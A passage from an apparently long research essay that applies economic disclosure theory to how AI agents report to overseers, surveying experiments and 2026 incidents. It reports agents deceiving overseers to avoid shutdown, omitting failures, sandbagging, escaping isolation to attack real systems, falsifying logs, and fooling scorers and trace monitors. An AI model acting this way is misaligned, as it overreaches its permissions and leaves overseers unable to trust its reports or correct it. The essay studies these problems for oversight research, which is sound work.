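| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Misdirected without false claims | Did not deceive |
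|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The last three columns leave out the few agents that didn't try to avoid Bob. An agent could both reveal the secret and mislead the others in the same run.

The instruction has the same effect as a disclosure cost in the theory. The private messages are the same at every level, so the fall from 71% to 1% is due to the instruction, not to a change in what the agents could find out. But the experiment doesn't measure the size of this cost, so it can't test a formula such as the cost model's threshold of 2c.

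The agents also depart from the theory, in which a truthful sender facing a high cost stays silent. The share that deceived rose from 59% without an instruction to 76% with a moderate one. The agents probably deceived because the chair's questions made silence conspicuous, so they had to give something in place of the real reason. With the moderate instruction, 28 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob did not deceive anyone, mostly because they declined to explain. They resemble the deception-averse people in the urn experiment. However, an agent that refuses to explain can prolong the deadlock, and only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid division of work.

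These results don't show that agents withhold information out of self-interest. The employee had good reason to keep their secret private, and the agent had nothing of its own to protect. The same conversations contained a second awkward fact, that Alice and Carol were unprepared for the task without Bob. Agents revealed this 25% of the time with no instruction, 12% with the moderate instruction and 16% with the strict one. They treated it as ordinary work information, probably because the instructions were mainly about private messages concerning colleagues. The strict instruction therefore suppressed the secret, which it clearly covered, but had much less effect on the second fact. All the results come from one scenario, so the exact rates may not carry over to others.

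An operator's confidentiality instruction could keep facts from an overseer even if the agent has no motive of its own to hide them.

### When the agent has something to lose

A 2026 experiment with GPT-5 tested self-protection more directly. The model played Alex, an AI team lead that had wrongly dismissed a warning before an operational failure. Only Alex could see the data that proved the mistake. An honest report might lead the company to shut Alex down or reduce its role. The prompt made clear that the overseer would accept the report without an audit.

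Alex deceived a human overseer in 56% of runs and an AI overseer in 94%. The deceptive reports to a human misled only by leaving out the warning or describing events as if they had happened automatically. About half of the deceptive reports to an AI did the same, while the rest also made things up, such as a review that never took place. Alex therefore used omission or framing without fabrication in about 56% of runs with a human overseer and 47% with an AI overseer, and fabrication accounted for the higher total with the AI.

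This breakdown is rough, because it is based on only about 20 transcripts for each kind of overseer. The prompt also gave Alex the long-term goal of keeping its team and the company successful, so the experiment shows that GPT-5 would withhold damaging facts to serve a goal it had been given, but not that it would have such a goal otherwise. Newer models didn't give useful results because they too often realised that they were being tested.

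### What a count of false claims misses

Many tests would give a perfect score to an agent that hides a fact without lying. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. In the central cases, the company owes the customer something, such as a refund to their card, but would rather not provide it. The model first answers a neutral question to show that it knows what the company owes. It then talks to a simulated customer under private instructions that favour the company but do not tell it to lie.

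The preliminary question is a strength because it largely rules out ignorance as an explanation for denying the refund. But the study counts a lie only if the judge can quote a false statement by the agent, and under its instructions, omission and steering are not false claims. An agent that praises store credit and never mentions the card refund therefore has a deception rate of zero. If the customer doesn't challenge the agent, the simulation slightly raises the customer's trust.

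The study records whether the agent ever told the customer about the option they were owed. Among the 15 models with stored transcripts, agents lied in 21.9% of conversations in which the company owed the customer something. In 67% of the conversations with a lie, the agent also never told the customer about that option.

The missing figure is how often agents that told no lies kept quiet about the option. Lie-free conversations make up about 78% of the total, so if agents stayed silent in even, say, a fifth of them, silence without a lie would be more common (about 16% of all conversations) than silence with a lie (about 15%). The judge's existing records would be enough to calculate the real figure.

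### Penalties for lying and penalties for misleading

An overseer could penalise an agent for making false statements, for leaving the reader with a false belief, or for both. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) show in *Truth and Deception* that the two penalties can have opposite effects.

In their model, the sender has a signal s about the true state θ, but the available language describes it imperfectly. The literally true report is s + x, where x is a quirk of the language that the sender can see and the receiver can't. A standard form that counts passed tests, for example, might flatter one program and undersell another. The sender chooses a report r, the receiver forms an estimate P(r), and the sender's payoff is

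P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ | s])².

The first term rewards a high estimate by the receiver. The second penalizes lying and grows as the report moves away from the literal truth. The third penalizes deception and grows as the receiver's estimate moves away from the sender's own.

Suppose s reveals the state exactly, and the state and the quirk each have mean 0 and variance 1. The model then gives these results for three pairs of penalties.

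| Lying penalty (c) | Deception penalty (e) | Average exaggeration | Share of uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |

A higher lying penalty reduces exaggeration but makes the report less informative, because the sender keeps closer to the literal wording even where it gives the wrong impression. A higher deception penalty encourages the sender to correct for the quirk, so the receiver learns more. Because the receiver then relies more on the report, the sender has more reason to exaggerate. A rational receiver can subtract the exaggeration because it is predictable, but a credulous one would be misled.

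The sender in the model always makes a report, so the model applies to omission only by analogy. A penalty for false statements does not affect an agent that leaves out a failed test, but a penalty for deception does. However, an overseer can impose a deception penalty only if it can observe enough to know both the facts and what the reader came to believe. Bertomeu and Cheynel also show that an extra penalty for reports that are both untrue and misleading can make communication informative with little loss to the sender, but by the same analogy, that penalty would not affect a truthful omission.

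Telling agents not to lie may not work as a lying penalty. When Taraz and colleagues added an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf, 30 of 100 agents made false claims and 34 misdirected, compared with 28 and 38 without the instruction. One reason may be that agents talked themselves out of their doubts. Of the 20 agents in the main experiment that acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false but made it anyway, 18 first argued the doubt away.

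### Innocent explanations

An omission doesn't prove that an agent meant to hide something. It might have kept its report short, lost track of an early event in a long task, or failed to see that a fact mattered.

Guo and colleagues found that strict answer formats, such as a choice from a list, account for many unreported failures. When they removed the format requirement, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 88% to 48% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 73% for Kimi K2 and from 88% to 53% for GLM-4.5. Lack of space therefore seems to matter, but agents that could write freely still left about half or more of their failures unreported.

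When Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented the study at a conference, they added a test in which the agent had a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With a broken file reader, unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25%. With a missing download tool, they fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%. The reporting tool gives the agent a place to report problems, but it also signals that failure is an acceptable result, so having a place to report does not fully explain even the larger drop.

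Agents may leave out some failures because they have lost track of them. In the download tasks, the agent had to do more work after the failure. When that work was removed, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek, from 90% to 76% for Kimi and from 63% to 60% for GLM. The drop is consistent with some forgetting, although an agent with no other work to describe also has less opportunity to change the subject. AgentDecept's runs averaged 16 turns, and longer runs did not consistently contain more deception. But its judge treats anything the agent saw earlier as known, so it can't distinguish an agent that hid a fact from one that lost track of it.

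Forgetting can't explain every case. Guo and colleagues found logs in which an agent recorded finding no value for a drug dose and then gave a specific number.

Agents may leave a problem out of their reports because they don't realise it matters to the user. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a tool error as a minor glitch because it appears as a short line of text that doesn't tell them what to do next. DeepSeek may have seen its new resignation letter as a repair that needed no comment. When Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, unreported problems fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83% to 50% for Kimi and from 78% to 30% for GLM. Agents that could follow this instruction had evidently noticed the problem, but they may not have realised before that the user would want to know.

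A better test would compare how often agents leave out good and bad news. An agent that is merely brief or forgetful should omit favourable facts about as often as equally prominent unfavourable ones, whereas a strategic agent should omit mainly the unfavourable ones. The studies of unreported failures count only problems, so they can't be used for this comparison. The closest evidence is Grok's switch to leaving out unfavourable attributes in the language-model tournament described earlier. That looks strategic, but it involved one pair of models in a game that rewarded persuasion, and an agent reporting on its own work may behave differently.

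## Which conditions hold when an AI system reports to an overseer

Economists designed the models of withholding for sellers and managers. Most of the evidence on whether the same premises hold for AI systems comes from investigations of incidents in 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises should have been offline, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a larger incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Scientific American's *AI agents went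 rogue again* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

| Source | Cases | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 incidents | No attempt found |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 agent transcripts | Frequent reasoning about getting past automated checks, very little about hiding from people |
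| Scientific American | 122 test runs | One agent, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | 44 incidents | 25 combined overreach with deception, and in 5 the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer review |

Anthropic's finding is about what the models did, not how complete their reports were. At least two of the four incidents ended mid-task, one because the session timed out and one because the agent used up its budget. The finding is therefore little evidence of what the agents would have left out of a summary. METR's 25 out of 44 can't be read as a rate, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and relied on companies' public reports for most of the rest.

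### What the agent knew

A log of an agent's actions records the files it opened and the messages it received. An overseer who reads it can see whether the agent encountered a given fact during its task, which removes the doubt in Dye's model about whether the sender has the information. Logs are usually reliable, although Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

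Disclosure theory's assumption that a sender either has a fact or lacks it does not fit Claude Mythos 5 well, because a model can meet a fact without recognising it. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation, and it clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, these tools picked up a signal that it was real. The tools can invent things, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

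An overseer can look for withheld information in a model's reasoning trace, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting, but the trace may not reveal it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that a trace can help a monitor catch misbehaviour without reflecting the model's underlying computation. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cites studies in which traces omitted decisive information, and one in which models had settled on an answer before the trace showed it.

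Traces are also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are shorter than its predecessor's, are sometimes nearly empty, and often omit the evidence a monitor needs. Much of the gap between the two models closes when their traces are equally long. In two tests, however, a planted cue shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the cue. In one of those tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the cue more often than its predecessor's did, even though its traces were less candid. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar difficulties with their newest models.

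Logs don't record what a model learned in training, such as whether it can do a certain task. An overseer can ask the model, but its answers are only partly reliable. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that models largely recognise the questions they can answer and partly recognise the ones they can't. Reports on internal states are harder to trust. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such a report counts as introspection only if it depends on something inside the model that the input alone doesn't reveal. Several apparent successes fail this test, because a program that saw only the input did equally well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have.

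A model can also deny knowledge because of its training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The best way to extract the fact was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. This method works for an auditor who already suspects a secret.

Dye's premise holds much better for knowledge inside the AI model than for facts in the log. Unlike Dye's senders, an AI model that lacks a piece of information may not detect the gap.

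### More evidence than anyone can read

Many of the transcripts from the OpenAI incident were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Wijk and colleagues had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts. They used about $400,000 worth of AI credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search them, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could check.

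Anthropic searched more broadly. It scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, which dated from January and was discovered only in August.

In Milgrom's model of selection, the sender can show only a few pieces of evidence. An AI agent can hand over its whole log, but the effect is similar because the overseer can read only a little of it and will mostly rely on the agent's summary. Unlike the receiver in the model, the overseer need not guess how many results were left out, because software can count the tests the agent ran. In the urn experiment, though, people who knew how many results were left out still didn't discount enough for selection.

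When another model reads transcripts for the overseer, it becomes a second sender. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them, since about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read reasoning traces would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Each reader passes on only part of what it received, as in Antić and Pei's chain of agents.

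### Does the agent want to look strong or weak?

An agent rewarded for completing tasks has an incentive to appear successful. Many agents in the OpenAI incident had tasks they could not complete by the permitted route. They spent much of their effort making a forbidden solution look legitimate to the automated scorer.

In a capability test, a model can instead have an incentive to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models underperformed after prompts indicated that high scores would lead to shutdown or the removal of their knowledge. In the paper's own experiments, optimising the prompt made the effect much stronger, and the models needed no training in deception.

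OpenAI notes that an observer who sees only a model's actions would struggle to distinguish sandbagging from inability. It also found that Astra could sandbag without detection when told to. One method from clinical psychology is to look for scores below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses gets 16 or fewer right only about 2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks the first option scores 25, the average score for guessing.

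The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the model expects a high score to lead to. An overseer may be able to infer the direction from the setting, but this is harder when, as with some tests, the result decides both whether a company can sell a model and whether it must restrict that model. Even a small doubt about the direction matters, as the earlier examples showed. Nearly all the evidence of sandbagging comes from prompts that ask for it or spell out the consequences of doing well, so it doesn't show how common sandbagging is in ordinary tests.

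### Different readers, different costs

An agent's user, its operator, the developer and a regulator may all read some version of its report, and agents respond to who is reading. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when it was assured that operators would not read the answer. The agents in the OpenAI incident distinguished more sharply between audiences. They freely shared discoveries with one another, even when this did not help their own tasks, but they tried to hide their methods from the scorer and none of them alerted a human.

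In the theory, a sender may have to reveal more when it reports privately to each audience than when it reports publicly. But a developer who keeps complete logs can read all of the agent's messages, including those that other readers can't see.

Regulators and the public depend on the developer's own disclosures. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators of how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each disclosed some of the five but not all, and that at least one of the three had disclosed each indicator. One reason to keep raw traces private is that competitors could train their own models on them, which is a proprietary cost in Dye's sense. Wijk and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by agreeing that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, provided the report stated whether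 anything important was missing. Such a statement comes close to the proof of completeness that Milgrom's model requires.

The clearest disclosure cost for an agent is an instruction to keep something confidential, as in the Trilemma study. A full report also uses up the agent's budget and the reader's patience. The incidents suggest that having nowhere to report is another disclosure cost, though the theory seldom includes it. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans. Some of these reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others that there was no one to tell.

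Agents sometimes tried to stop but could not. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target and tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic also reran another incident, this time letting the model quit if it gave a valid reason and promising not to penalize it. The model always quit within four turns of its target going offline. An overseer would have been wrong to read either agent's silence as concealment.

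### When agents learn of a problem and when they report it

The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human turn. An agent can therefore learn of a problem many hours before anyone expects to hear from it. The log records the order of events, so an overseer can measure the delay afterwards, which is rarely possible with a company's managers.

Little of the delay in these incidents looks like the strategic waiting in the economic models. The closest case in the OpenAI incident is an agent that considered keeping a method from the other agents until it had finished using it, in case their activity led someone to close the loophole. The agents that considered telling humans dropped the idea rather than planning to do so later.

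An agent's willingness to admit something can also change while the overseer waits. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%. It fell to nearly zero after the system condensed the model's earlier history to save space, then rose to about 40% after the system did so again. In the economic models, evidence stays the same while the sender holds it. For a long-running agent, asking early may matter more than penalising delay.

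The companies' announcements came close together. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and nine days later, on 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the UK institute's report to 4 August, and Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards. Acharya and colleagues predict that bad news will cluster like this when senders have been holding it back. But Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old transcripts, so the announcements may have clustered because the first disclosure prompted others to look for problems, rather than because they released ones they already knew about.

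### What the overseer can do that a buyer cannot

A developer can restart an AI system from any point in its log, change one fact and watch what it does, whereas a buyer who meets a seller once can't find out what the seller would have said in other circumstances.

Rerunning an agent shows how much its behaviour depends on chance. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. A single honest report might be just as unrepresentative of how a model usually reports.

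Rerunning an incident with changed facts shows what the agent was responding to. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In reruns, it interacted with the company's site 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate, but a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a stronger note from the operator cut it to zero.

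The same method could test for selective reporting, which would help distinguish strategic omission from brevity. An overseer could change a test result from a pass to a fail, keep everything else the same, and count how often the agent mentions the result in each version. If an agent left out failures 30% of the time and passes 10% of the time, the difference would be two standard errors with 30 reruns of each version.

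Overseers can also question copies of the agent. Copies that saw the evidence without the history judged it more accurately, as with Mythos 5. Copies that kept the history gave less stable answers. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of cases that it had authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 tended to do the reverse, withdrawing its admission of some chance of real harm 56% of the time when Anthropic asked why it was continuing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections.

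All these methods work less well if the model suspects a test. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence about the model. Overseers may also lack access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model in the OpenAI incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Users usually can't restart an agent from a chosen point or read its full log, so they are closer to the buyer's position.

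The most important difference is that a developer can change what the sender is rewarded for. Hart and colleagues showed that a receiver may gain nothing by committing to a policy in advance, but their theorem takes the sender's preferences as given. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training. Davies and Bearman warn, however, that penalising particular content in reasoning traces pushes models to hide bad intentions without changing their behaviour.

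### Do models reason their way to an equilibrium?

One objection to applying disclosure theory to AI systems is that they don't reason the way the theory requires. Unraveling depends on senders working out how staying silent would affect their payoff, and on beliefs that match how the other side behaves.

The incidents give this objection some support. The agents at OpenAI worked hard to deceive a scorer that would read their transcripts, but OpenAI did not use such a scorer. Mythos 5 was also inconsistent in ways that are hard to explain as strategy. When Anthropic reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

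Agents with mistaken beliefs can still behave strategically. At least 20% of the agents in the OpenAI transcripts expressed clear interest in tampering with their records, and their stated aim was to influence the scorer. They were wrong about who their audience was, but they were still choosing what to show it.

A stronger reply is that training can produce withholding without any such reasoning. Suppose a developer trains the agent in the running example with a grader that grades a disclosed score at its true value and silence always at 0.5. Training reinforces whichever choice gets the higher grade, so the agent learns to hide scores below 0.5. If the developer keeps correcting the grade for silence to the average of the hidden scores, further training lowers the threshold each time, and unraveling proceeds without any inference by the agent. If nobody corrects the grader, the agent keeps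 hiding every score below 0.5.

Studies of reasoning traces show that models can learn to hide misbehaviour from an overseer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites research in which penalising bad reasoning led models to cheat while writing harmless-looking traces. In another study it cites, models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their traces.

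Other evidence is less favourable to the reply. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's traces, yet they became less informative anyway. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but it did not become more common as training went on. Missing information therefore does not prove that training rewarded leaving it out. The studies that do show an effect of training looked at traces. Developers often hope to keep traces free of such pressure, but they routinely train models on how good their final answers look. A direct test would train agents to write reports for graders that score omissions differently, and check whether the facts the agents leave out change accordingly.
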